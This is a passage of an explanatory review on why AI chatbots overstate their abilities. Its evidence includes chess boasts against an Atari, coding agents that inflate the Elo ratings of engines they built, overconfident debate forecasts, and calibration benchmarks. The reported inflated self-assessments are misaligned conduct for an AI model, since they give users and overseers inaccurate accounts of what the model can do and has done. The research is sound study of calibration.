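Copilot's claim to think 10 to 15 moves ahead is false if it means searching through the possible replies, but harder to judge if it means following a single line of play that far. A reasoning model can write out such a line, but none of these tests checks how often the line is accurate or the replies in it are sensible. Copilot also promised to keep track of the game. Current models rarely play illegal moves when the prompt contains the position, but the Blindfold results are for models from 2025, and Caruso gave Copilot screenshots, which these tests don't use.

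ChatGPT's claim to be a strong player was false of GPT-4o by any of these measures. The claim is at least defensible for GPT-6 Astra on high effort if "strong" means better than most casual players, but false if it means master strength. It is unknown whether a current chatbot would easily beat Video Chess, as all three predicted in 2025, because the Atari program has no rating in any of these tests and nobody seems to have published a rematch with the newest models. GPT-6 Astra would probably win if it were given the position in text and plenty of time to think, but the outcome would be much less certain if it had to play from screenshots on whatever setting the chat window uses.

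## How far predicted success exceeds results in games and contests

None of the three chatbots in the Atari trials gave a probability of winning, as far as the published accounts show, so nobody can quantify their overconfidence. No published study seems to have asked a 2026 model to forecast its own results at a board game or poker either. Kaggle's Game Arena had added poker and the hidden-role game Werewolf by early 2026, but Joshi (2026) points out in *Confident at the moment of action* that the Arena ranks models only by outcomes and doesn't check their beliefs about the parts of a game they can't see.

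The most closely related evidence comes from chess engines that AI agents built, debates between models, a chess variant with a hidden royal piece, and a drawing game. Models were usually more confident than their results justified, by anywhere from a few percentage points to more than 60, though a few underestimated themselves.

### Ratings for home-made chess engines

*Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026) examines 34 chess engines built by coding agents, which are language models that write and run software with little supervision. For 15 of the engines, the agent also wrote a script to estimate the engine's Elo rating. Four estimates came within 150 points of an outside measurement, and the other eleven were 200 to 1,100 points too high. There were no large underestimates, as there would have been if the errors were random.

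An engine that is 200 rating points weaker than its estimated rating scores about 0.24 points per game, instead of 0.5, against an opponent who really has that rating. One that is 1,100 rating points weaker scores about one point in 560 games.

The agents had at least written scripts to measure the engine's strength, so these estimates differ from the boasts Caruso heard, but some of the scripts were poor. Two of the four accurate estimates came from scripts that played at least 100 games at each of several opponent strengths. Even the most accurate estimate, which was one point off, is about 180 points too high under a later refinement of the outside measurement. The ratings also describe programs that the agents had written, so they are better evidence of how agents judge their own work than of how a chatbot judges its own play.

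Human chess players overrate themselves too, though by less. *Overconfidence Persists Despite Years of Accurate, Precise, Public, and Continuous Feedback* covers 3,388 rated tournament players with an average of 18.8 years of experience. On average, they put their ability 89 points above their ratings, which implies an expected score of about 0.63 against an equally rated opponent, instead of the correct 0.5. Some of that gap may be justified, since ratings lag behind improving players. Still, years of public results evidently hadn't removed all of their excess confidence.

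### Debates in which both sides expected to win

In 2025, Prasad and Nguyen organised 60 debates on policy questions among ten language models. After each of the three rounds in a debate, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. A debate has two sides and one winner, like a chess game without draws, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100, and overconfidence can be measured without knowing who won.

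Exactly one side wins each debate, so the average success rate across both sides is always 50%, regardless of which models are better or how the judges decide. Well-calibrated forecasts must therefore also average about 50% across both sides of all the debates. A strong model may be right to give itself an 80% chance against a weak one, but the weak one should then give itself about 20%.

The models' average confidence in winning was 72.9% after the first round and 83.3% after the last, which exceeded their 50% win rate by 22.9 and 33.3 percentage points. The first figure isn't quite a prediction made in advance, because the models had already given their opening speeches. If every model had said exactly 83.3%, the Brier score would have been about 0.36, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

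In 61.7% of the debates, both sides put their chances of winning at 75% or more. They can't both have been likely to win, but it is harder to tell which side was wrong. Each side knows its own planned arguments better than its opponent's, so two sensible debaters could both put their chances at 60% in a particular debate. Over many debates, though, this difference in information can't justify average estimates above 50%, because half of all debaters lose.

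The rise in confidence is perhaps more surprising than the high starting point. After the first round, both sides had seen the same speeches. A strong rebuttal should make the side that gave it more confident and the other side less confident by the same amount, but the average confidence across both sides rose by about ten points.

The models may have been overconfident because they didn't know how strong their opponents were and assumed they were weak. Prasad and Nguyen also had models debate identical copies of themselves. Average confidence started lower, at 64.1%, but still rose to 75.2%. In another version, they told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%. Average confidence started at 50.0% and rose to 57.1%.

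Telling the models the odds removed their overconfidence at the start but only about a third of its later growth. A debater might have good reason to raise its estimate above 50% after an unusually strong round, but the copy it was debating should then have lowered its own. The starting figure of 50.0% is weak evidence that the models understood the odds, because they could have just repeated the number in the instructions.

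The debates are a clearer case of overconfidence than ChatGPT's requests to restart the Atari match, which were partly excusable, because nothing about the debates gave both sides a reason to become more confident. But the debaters gave their ratings without knowing the judges' decision, so their rising confidence doesn't show how they would have responded to losing.

### Confidence about a hidden piece

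Joshi instead tested beliefs about where an important enemy piece is. He invented a chess variant called Regent Chess, in which a player wins immediately by capturing the opponent's Regent. The king starts as the Regent, but from their fourth turn, players may secretly transfer that role to another of their pieces, and they may do so again after 15 more moves.

On every turn, the model replied with a move and its probabilities for which enemy piece was the Regent. The software logged each secret transfer, so Joshi could check these probabilities after the game. He ran the full set of tests only on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, which played 80 games against a simple program with a fixed strategy.

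In the first batch of games, Flash-Lite captured 22 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being the Regent, and none of them was. In the second batch, 1 of 40 such pieces was the Regent. If these probabilities had been well calibrated, Flash-Lite would have been right at least 31 times out of 62 instead of once.

The Regent was very hard to locate in this game. Once the rules no longer settled where it was, Joshi found no method that reliably beat a uniform guess, which gives every enemy piece the same probability (about 6% each with 16 pieces on the board). Even a hand-built tracker with access to the game's internal state failed to do so. Flash-Lite can therefore be faulted for being so sure, though not for failing to find the Regent.

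According to Joshi, a count based on captures also makes the model's beliefs look worse than they generally were, because a piece that is open to capture is less likely than others to be the Regent. He therefore scored its probabilities on every turn after the opening as well. The problem was less extreme on this measure, but Flash-Lite still did worse than the uniform guess. Its Brier score was 0.059 higher in the first batch and 0.070 higher in the second.

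Joshi also counted high-confidence captures for three other models, one of them at two settings:

| Model | Correct high-confidence captures | 95% interval for the rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 of 62 | 0.3% to 8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 of 14 | 4.0% to 39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7 of 24 | 14.9% to 49.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, with more room to reason | 4 of 10 | 16.8% to 68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4 of 8 | 21.5% to 78.5% |

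The intervals are wide and mostly overlap. Gemini 3.1 Pro's result is compatible with both good calibration and considerable overconfidence. The table makes it unlikely that every chatbot would be wrong 61 times out of 62.

Confidence about the Regent's location is different from confidence about winning, and a model can be wrong about the location and still win. In one game, Flash-Lite gave two squares a 70% and a 20% chance of holding the Regent and gave nothing to a third. It then captured a piece on the third square for ordinary tactical reasons and won because that piece was the Regent. Across 91 captures for which it had named at least two suspects, the piece it took was on its list only 26% of the time, about what chance would produce. Its stated beliefs seem to have had little influence on its moves.

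Joshi is the paper's only author, and he used AI tools heavily for the software, analysis and text. He ran the second batch as a replication, and its results closely matched the first, but no other researchers have repeated the experiment yet. Until they do, the result is best treated as one small model's behaviour against one opponent.

### Estimates before and after a drawing game

In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked for estimates before and after a game like Pictionary, in which the player guesses what a quick sketch depicts. They had 164 people play, and ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash each played 30 times in mid-2024.

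Each player began with five practice sketches and learned the right answer to each. The player then predicted how many of the next 20 sketches it would get right, guessed all 20 without feedback, and estimated how many it had got right.

Gemini predicted 10.03 correct answers on average, got 0.93, and afterwards estimated that it had got 14.40. Its overconfidence rose from about 46 percentage points before play to 67 after. ChatGPT predicted 13.23, got 12.50, and afterwards estimated 16.07, so its overconfidence rose from about 4 points to 18. People predicted 13.10, got 12.38, and afterwards estimated 12.87.

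Nobody had told Gemini that it had failed when it gave the estimate of 14.40, so the estimate doesn't show that it ignored its failure. It had only the sketches, its own guesses and whatever sense it had of how well they matched. The people had no more feedback than that, yet their average error fell from 2.95 sketches to 2.36, while ChatGPT's rose from 1.47 to 3.67. Cash and colleagues conclude that the chatbots largely failed to learn from their experience of the task, which seems right, though doing a task is different from knowing the result.

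Gemini's forecast before play may be better evidence that it neglected feedback, because it came after the five practice answers. Cash and colleagues scored only the main round, so Gemini's practice results are unknown. If it was as bad in practice as it was later, it would have had about a 79% chance of getting all five wrong. A player that got all five wrong and knew nothing else about its ability could estimate its success rate with a standard rule, which adds one success and one failure to the record. The rule gives one in seven, or about three sketches out of 20, while Gemini predicted ten. Five sketches are a small sample, but they should probably have lowered its forecast much further.

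Although Gemini was extremely overconfident, it seems to have been fairly good at telling its better guesses from its worse ones. Its AUROC was 0.74, close to ChatGPT's 0.76 and the human participants' 0.79. Gemini's figure is imprecise because only about 28 of its 600 guesses were right.

Cash and colleagues repeated the before-and-after design in early 2025 with two trivia games and added two Claude models. Every question had two possible answers, so random guessing would get half right. The first game used obscure facts that players could in principle look up, and the second used unpublished facts about an unnamed university. Again, players learned the answers to a few practice questions but got no feedback in the main rounds. The table gives the averages for all three games as percentages of the questions.

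| Game | Player | Forecast | Actual | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 66 | 62 | 64 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 66 | 63 | 80 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 50 | 5 | 72 |
| Obscure facts | People | 51 | 52 | 44 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 78 | 63 | 78 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67 | 45 | 75 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64 | 73 | 68 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 67 | 60 | 62 |
| University facts | People | 60 | 52 | 56 |
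| | ChatGPT-4o | 76 | 54 | 76 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 59 | 56 | 67 |
| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 63 | 64 | 68 |
| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 60 | 47 | 58 |

Gemini's estimate went up after play in all three games. Haiku's went down in both of its games and became more accurate each time, though it was still too high. Sonnet underrated itself before play in both games, by 9 points in the first and about 1 in the second. So finishing a task without feedback doesn't make every chatbot more confident.

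The chatbots' forecasts in the table vary much less than their results. The forecasts run from 50% to 78%, and the scores from 5% to 73%. A model that predicted about 65% on every task would produce roughly this pattern. Its forecast would look accurate on a task where it happened to score about 65%, but would be far too high on one where it scored 5%.

### Forecasts of other people's contests

The same habit could explain why some chatbots look well calibrated when they forecast contests they aren't playing in. Cash and colleagues had ChatGPT-3.5 and Google's Bard, which later became Gemini, predict the winners of American football games. ChatGPT's predicted accuracy was 67.1% and its actual accuracy was 66.4%. Bard's predicted accuracy was 65.7% and its actual accuracy was 56.7%. For nine Oscar categories, Gemini's predicted and actual scores both averaged 6.13 correct (68%), while ChatGPT's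 predicted accuracy was 65% and its actual accuracy was 58%.

All four expectations lie between 65% and 68%, so ChatGPT's estimate of its football accuracy may have been close because it had a good sense of how predictable the games were, or just because the number it usually gives happened to suit the task. The samples were also small, since each chatbot forecast the football games only once a week.

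More recent forecasts are less uniformly overconfident. *How the five AIs actually did*, a post on a personal blog, compares five models' confidence in their football (soccer) predictions with how often they were right. GPT-5.5 averaged 64% confidence and was right 56% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 63% and was right 64% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was underconfident by about 20 points, averaging 45% confidence and being right 65% of the time. One person's contest is a weak source, but the models differ enough to make a general statement about "chatbots" doubtful.

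In *AI World Cup 2026* (2026), ten AI assistants forecast the whole tournament before it began. Their final ranking depended mostly on how the benchmark scored the knockout stage, and much less on their match-by-match accuracy or stated confidence, so a high rank is not evidence of good calibration.

### Hard tasks and differences between models

A preregistered study by Michael, BenShushan and Bien (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Forecasts that vary too little would produce this pattern. Part of it is also plain arithmetic, because a model that nearly always fails can hardly predict fewer successes than it gets. For a chatbot that is poor at chess, a game against a competent engine is a hard task, so one would expect a large gap there. (Barkan and colleagues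 found overconfidence on programming tasks as well.)

The models differ a great deal, however. The broadest recent comparison, *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on multiple-choice questions rather than games. Each model answered 200 questions three times each. They covered spatial puzzles, exact arithmetic, the precise wording of well-known books, and facts that no model could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Each time, the model chose one of four answers and estimated the probability that its answer was right.

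The Brier scores ranged from 0.103, for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, to 0.367 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. A volunteer who answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. The best models did about as well as this one volunteer, since the difference is smaller than the variation between runs of the same model.

ffrench-Constant and colleagues compare the models with a random guesser that always says 25%, which would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. The comparison is a little unfair, though. A model that gets 60% of the questions right and says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated on average, yet it scores 0.24, which is worse than the random guesser. It loses points because its results are harder to predict than those of someone who is nearly always wrong.

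A fairer test is whether a model beats the score it would have got by stating its overall accuracy for every question. The last column gives that score, calculated from the accuracies in the paper.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score from always stating its accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| GPT-5, standard effort | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
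| GPT-5 mini | 72.1% | 0.131 | 0.201 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

The first four models clearly gave useful probabilities. Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole range, was right more often when it was more confident, and was somewhat underconfident on all four kinds of question. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done just as well by giving the same probability every time, and Flash-Lite would have done much better. Flash-Lite's confidence was nearly always either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and it had little to do with whether the answer was right.

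A newer model doesn't necessarily estimate its own ability better, since Flash-Lite did worse than both older Gemini 2.5 models. More reasoning helped GPT-5 up to a point, improving its score from 0.141 at low effort to 0.117 at standard, but the score was 0.121 at high effort. The benchmark doesn't cover GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4 Argon, so it is unknown whether the chatbots that currently play chess best also estimate their own ability well.

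Flash-Lite also produced the 1-in-62 result in Regent Chess, but Joshi argues that hidden pieces had much to do with that result. He reasons that a generally overconfident model would look bad everywhere, whereas about 99% of Flash-Lite's excess error at capture time came from the captures it was most confident about.

This argument isn't very convincing, because the Brier score squares each error. If the predicted event doesn't happen, a 5% forecast adds 0.0025 to the total and a 90% forecast adds 0.81, so confident mistakes will make up most of the total for nearly any overconfident model. The other two models in both studies also fit the simpler explanation. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in Regent Chess and tied for the best score on the questions, and GPT-5 mini came between it and Flash-Lite both times. Three models are too few to prove much, but most likely Joshi happened to test an unusually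 overconfident model, and a typical chatbot would have a smaller gap.

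## Why models claim too much

Chatbots' overconfidence has several plausible causes, which could all be at work at once. Some lie in the training text, some in the later training that turns a language model into an assistant, and some in the conversation itself. Chess tests bear most directly on one cause, the gap between talking about chess and playing it. The controlled experiments on the other causes mostly used quiz questions, so applying their results to a chatbot's claim that it can beat an Atari requires an extra inference.

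### Chess engines in the training text

A language model learns from its training text which statements tend to follow which. Much of the writing about computer chess is about engines such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and later Stockfish and AlphaZero. A chatbot that has described itself as an AI may therefore answer a question about chess with claims that would be true of an engine.

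The Atari boasts fit this explanation quite well. Gemini compared itself to a modern engine, and Copilot said how many moves it could look ahead, which is how people usually describe engines. But ChatGPT's boast came out of a conversation about Stockfish and AlphaZero, so the association could have come from that conversation as easily as from the training text.

A new model's own chess results can't be in that text, because its developers collect the text before the model exists. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, analyse what a model does with facts that it has had no chance to learn, such as an obscure person's birthday. They start from a task that is easier than writing true statements, which is sorting true ones from false ones. Imagine a pile in which half the statements are true ones from the training text and half are false ones picked at random.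 The model sorts the pile by calling a statement true if its probability of writing it is above a certain threshold. Kalai and colleagues prove that

share of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × share of sorting mistakes − (number of true statements ÷ number of false statements) − δ

where δ measures a kind of miscalibration that they argue is small after the first stage of training. For birthdays that never appear in the training text, sorting is no better than tossing a coin, so the share of mistakes is about a half and the first term is about 1. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays for every right one, so the second term is close to zero. The model will then be wrong nearly every time.

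A new model's chess rating is a bit like one of these missing birthdays, because the model has no specific information about it, although results for earlier chatbots give some idea. The proof doesn't show whether the model will guess too high or too low. A model with no information about its strength could just as easily claim to be a beginner, and the association with engines would explain why it claims to be an expert instead.

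That association can't fully explain the overconfidence, because models were also overconfident in the drawing game and the policy debates, which have no famous engines. It probably explains the content of the chess claims, such as the look-ahead figures, better than it explains overconfidence in general. A researcher could test it by asking a model how well it plays chess and how well it plays a newly invented game, choosing a game that it plays as badly as chess. If the association with engines is the cause, the model should claim to be much better at chess.

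### Chess talk and chess play

People who can explain a pawn fork can usually spot one on the board, so fluent human writing about chess goes with at least some ability to play. A model that has learned to write this way may also claim that ability, even if its moves are much worse than its explanations.

ChatGPT gave solid advice while it was losing to the Atari at chess. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 often made illegal chess moves even though it could tell which piece stood where.

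These results show that a model's skill at explaining chess can differ from its skill at playing it, but they don't show that fluency causes models to overstate their ability. To test that, researchers could train a model to explain chess better without improving its play, then check whether it claims a higher rating.

The gap between how a model talks about chess and how it plays doesn't fully explain its overconfidence. If the talk carries no information about the play, the model's claims should be inaccurate, but they could be too low as well as too high. Models were also overconfident in the debates that Prasad and Nguyen organised, where talking was the whole task.

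### Confidence borrowed from people

Human writing contains many confident claims, and a model may learn to reproduce the confidence as well as the facts. Steyvers and Peters mention training data as one possible reason for language models' overconfidence. On this account, a model expresses as much confidence as the kind of speaker it is imitating would. An able speaker's confidence is often justified, but a model that copies it without the ability will overclaim most on the tasks it is worst at.

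Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, tested part of this idea with GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B. They used multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology, from high-school to PhD level. Each model saw ten questions at a time and estimated how many it could answer correctly, without answering them. It answered the questions in response to a separate prompt. The researchers then had the models do both tasks in the role of an expert on the subject, a layman, or a randomly chosen person.

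All three models gave higher estimates of their own ability when playing experts and lower ones when playing laymen, but their accuracy stayed about the same. A model playing a layman convincingly would also have gotten more questions wrong, so the low estimates weren't just good acting.

A chatbot that slipped into the role of a chess champion could overclaim in the same way. This is an inference, since Xu and colleagues didn't test games, and nobody seems to have told the Atari chatbots to act as experts. Playing a role can also lower confidence. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B became underconfident in every role that Xu and colleagues assigned by race, gender or age.

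In the same paper, GPT-4o's confidence depended heavily on whether it had just answered the questions. Xu and colleagues gave it 100 short factual questions from a hard set called SimpleQA, and 100 from an easier set, in three ways:

| How GPT-4o gave its confidence | Hard set: confidence | Hard set: accuracy | Easier set: confidence | Easier set: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With each answer | 87% | 31% | 77% | 74% |
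| After answering a batch of questions | 78% | 36% | 78% | 74% |
| Without answering | 25% | 36% | 75% | 74% |

When GPT-4o answered the questions, its confidence was roughly 80% on both sets. That happened to be about right for the easier set but was far too high for the hard one. When it only estimated how many questions it could answer, its confidence on the hard set was much lower, and slightly too low.

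This makes the chatbots' boasts before the Atari matches harder to explain, because they hadn't yet played a move. But GPT-4o could see the questions when it made its estimates, and an unfamiliar name in a question is a clue that it may not know the answer, while a chatbot predicting a chess match can't see the positions that will arise. The effect of answering may be more relevant to confidence that rises during a task, as Gemini's did in the drawing game.

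Confidence borrowed from training text also does little to explain why models differ so much. Companies presumably train their models on broadly similar text, yet Claude Opus 4.6 gave useful probabilities on ConfidenceBench and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did not. Differences in later training are a more likely reason.

### Post-training and the reward for sounding sure

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, a stage called post-training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the effect of post-training by comparing six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families before and after it. The models answered multiple-choice exam questions from 57 subjects.

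They first looked at the probabilities that the models assigned to the answer letters. They measured expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence level and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Most of the increase in average error came from post-training, which raised it from about 6 percentage points to 19. It rose to 22 when the prompt also used the usual chat format, with separate user and assistant turns.

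Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in each of the four answers as a percentage. The average error was already about 39 points before post-training, and rose to 55 after it and 61 with the chat format. Some of the initial error may have arisen because models at that stage aren't good at following instructions, but we would also expect it if they had copied confident speech from the training text.

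One way in which post-training could raise confidence involves a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It has three main steps:

1. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to give the chosen answers higher scores than the rejected ones.
3. The chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the chatbot to get higher scores.

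Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested reward models for a bias toward high confidence scores. They took pairs of answers from a standard test set, one better and one worse, and added a confidence score to each answer. High scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10, and low scores were from 0 to 3. When the same answer appeared with a high confidence score and with a low one, the reward models consistently rated the high-confidence version higher, even if the answer was the worse of the original pair. When the worse answer had a high confidence score and the better answer had a low one, the reward models rated the worse answer higher much more often than they had without the scores.

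Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a right answer, 1 for a wrong one, and an extra half point for high confidence in either case. The chatbot then gains nothing by lowering its confidence on questions it is likely to get wrong, so training pushes it towards high confidence on everything.

Leng and colleagues found such a shift in existing models. Before RLHF, the models' stated confidence on a set of commonsense questions was spread over much of the scale, but afterwards it was mostly near the top.

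They write that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but in their own experiments training a Llama model, calibration error fell in 9 of the 12 comparisons they report. One reason is that the model became more accurate. When it wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems, its accuracy rose from 55% to 74% and its calibration error fell from 44 points to 26. If all of that error was overconfidence, its average confidence was about 98% before RLHF and nearly 100% after, so RLHF could hardly have raised it further.

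Leng and colleagues also ran a version of the experiment that better tests the proposed mechanism. In the ordinary version, the training prompts never asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's bias toward high scores had little opportunity to affect the chatbot. In the other version, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked for one. The Llama model's calibration error was then higher than with ordinary RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons, as one would expect if this bias caused the error.

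The same bias could produce a chess boast. A person comparing "I'd beat it easily" with "I don't know how well I'd do" can't check either statement, and may prefer the livelier one. Steyvers and Peters cite evidence that people are biased against answers that express uncertainty. Ash Minhas, who works at IBM, told Hong that people wouldn't use a system that said it wasn't sure. But Leng and colleagues attached numbers to answers instead of testing boasts, and they trained models of only 7 to 8 billion parameters. It is unknown whether the reward models behind ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini had the same bias in 2025.

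### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, point to another incentive. Developers judge their models largely by benchmarks that give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

Tests usually give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models can each correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions. One responds "I don't know" to the other 40, and scores 60. The second guesses, gets 4 of them right, and scores 64 despite giving 36 wrong answers. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, the second model would score 28. A guess with probability p of being right would then have an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, so guessing would raise a model's expected score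 only if p were above 50%. Developers who select and train models for high scores under the usual rule will tend to end up with models that guess.

The incentive to guess may explain why none of the chatbots said "I don't know" when Caruso asked about the Atari, though that would have been a reasonable reply. It doesn't explain why they guessed so high, because "I'd probably lose" is as much of an answer as "I'd win easily". The argument also concerns questions with definite answers, so it applies here only if a habit of guessing on exams carries over to casual conversation about chess. The reward model scores confident answers higher, which favours "I'd win easily" over "I'd probably lose" and so partly explains the high guesses.

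### Trust in its own words

Once a chatbot has made a claim, that claim becomes part of the text it continues from. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether this matters by showing the post-trained models a question with an answer already filled in. The same answer appeared either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message.

On average, the models stated 18 percentage points more confidence in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The difference was 35 points for the larger Qwen model but only 1.5 for the larger Llama model. The models were better calibrated when the answer seemed to come from the user, which suggests that most of the difference was unjustified trust in their own answers.

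Consistency with earlier claims can't explain a chatbot's first overconfident prediction, because the chatbot hasn't made any claims yet. It might help explain why ChatGPT kept predicting a win in a new game after it had played badly. Its own earlier predictions were in the conversation, but so were its blunders, and the experiment doesn't show which would have more influence on a chatbot's next prediction.

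### The playful challenge

People often boast before a match, so a boast is a natural reply to a playful challenge. Chatbots tend to follow the tone of a conversation, and a contest with a 1970s console invites joking. When Hong asked ChatGPT about its defeat, it joked like a good loser. She attributes the reply to autocompletion, in which ChatGPT produced what seemed the most likely thing to say after losing at chess. The same process could produce trash talk before a game.

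It isn't clear that Caruso challenged the chatbots playfully, since by his account ChatGPT proposed the match. The published excerpts don't show how much his messages encouraged the boasts.

Models are also overconfident when nobody is joking. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters rated their chances privately, and Cash and colleagues asked models to predict how many sketches they would get right. Banter therefore can't be the main cause of overconfidence in general, though it might make a chess boast more extreme. One could measure its effect by asking a chatbot for its chance of beating Video Chess, first in neutral words and then as a dare, each in 50 new conversations, and comparing the average answers.

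### Whether models can tell when they will succeed

These explanations don't settle whether a model has better information about its chances than its claims reflect. If it does, its claims could become more accurate without any change in its ability. Otherwise, its best forecast may be little more than an average based on past results.

Research on this goes back at least to 2022, when Kadavath and colleagues published *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Steyvers and Peters describe one of their methods, in which researchers ask a model whether an answer it wrote is true and use the probability it assigns to "true" as its confidence.

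Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used this method alongside stated percentages and found that the models' probabilities were better calibrated than their stated confidence, both before and after post-training, though post-training made both worse. Before post-training, the six models had an average calibration error of about 10 points when measured by the probability of "true" and 39 points when measured by stated percentages. After post-training, in the chat format, the errors were about 29 and 61 points.

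That method measures confidence in an answer the model has already seen. A forecast before a chess match is more like predicting success from the question alone. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of prediction on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity after it had read a question and before it wrote anything. They averaged the activity for questions the model went on to answer correctly and subtracted the average for those it got wrong. The result is a direction in the space of possible activity. The further a new question's activity lies in that direction, the more likely the model should be to answer correctly. The researchers note that Kadavath and colleagues had tried a similar method on older models but released no code.

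Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found the direction using trivia questions, then tested it on questions about cities, birth years, Olympic medals and simple sums. On these, it separated future successes from failures better than the models' stated confidence did. It also outperformed classifiers that predicted success from the question's wording alone, so it reflected more than how hard the questions looked. As few as 160 trivia questions were enough to find a fairly good direction.

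However, it was close to useless on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems that take several steps, and no other method worked well there either. A chess game is probably more like those problems than like a trivia question, since the result depends on many moves and the opponent's replies. A model might therefore have a useful internal signal about whether it knows someone's birth year, but not about whether it will beat an Atari at chess.

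Karvonen's small chess model internally estimated the strength of the players in a game transcript. A chatbot that has only been asked how well it plays has no moves to base such an estimate on. It might be able to make one once a game is under way, but its stated forecast would not necessarily reflect that estimate.

Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models act on such information. Each model first took a quiz alone. It then got the same questions again in the Delegate Game, where it could answer each one or pass it to a teammate, aiming to get as many right as possible between them. Before the game, it received the teammate's results on some practice questions. The model never had to state its confidence, but if it could detect which questions it was likely to get wrong, it should have passed those more often.

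Ackerman calculated the partial correlation between a model's decision to answer a question and whether it had got that question right in the first quiz, controlling for visible clues such as topic and length. A score of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Many models scored significantly above zero, and newer ones generally did better, but the highest score across 17 models and four sets of questions was only 0.3. Ackerman also compared the decisions with the probabilities the models had assigned to the possible answers in the first quiz, which indicate uncertainty more directly than correctness does. By that measure, the best model reached nearly 0.5.

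Models do seem to have a weak but usable sense of what they know, but the models tested used it badly. Some hardly ever passed a question to their teammate, even when the teammate had got every practice question right. OpenAI's models were significantly biased towards answering for themselves in all but one of their tests, and GPT-5 without reasoning was the most biased. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than its stronger member would have alone, by about 5 points on one set of questions and 9 on another.

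*Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an earlier interim report on these experiments, found that Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed too many questions to their teammate, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed too few. A similar pattern appeared when there was no teammate and models could skip questions, so misjudging the teammate doesn't fully explain it. The models tended to be more overconfident on reasoning questions than on factual ones, which suggests they may also be overconfident about chess. Ackerman suspects that post-training is partly responsible for the differences between companies.

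### Role-play or estimate

A boast could be just a line that suits the conversation, or it could express an estimate, however poor, of the chatbot's chances.

A good deal of evidence supports the role-play explanation. Xu and colleagues found that models changed their estimates to suit an assigned role. In the Delegate Game, Ackerman found that models' decisions often depended at least as much on how hard a question would seem to people as on the models' own performance on it. He describes this as a tendency to "play a part". Gemini first predicted that it would dominate the Atari, then predicted in the same conversation that it would struggle, without having played a move.

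Role-play doesn't seem to fully explain the boasts, though, because GPT-4o's confidence depended on the difficulty of the task as well as its role. It gave higher estimates as an expert than as a layman, but it also predicted it would answer 75% of the easier factual questions and only 25% of the hard ones. The models' choices in the Delegate Game also depended partly on their knowledge, although no one had asked them to describe their ability.

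A model's stated forecast is probably part estimate and part role-play, and the mix depends on what the model is given. GPT-4o was given the actual questions, and nothing in the task invited boasting. The Atari chatbots had no position to assess and no record of their own games, and they were chatting about a contest, where a boast would fit. Their claims were probably mostly role-play.

If so, a chatbot can withdraw such a boast because modesty now suits the conversation, without changing any estimate of its ability. It could at least base an estimate on results from its own games.

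## What changes when a model sees its own results

A chatbot that can see its own results has better evidence about its playing strength than it had when it first claimed to play well. In experiments with coding tasks, some models made better decisions after seeing their results and others hardly changed, but all of them still overestimated their chances of success. Nobody seems to have published a similar experiment with chess or any other board game.

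### How far an estimate should move

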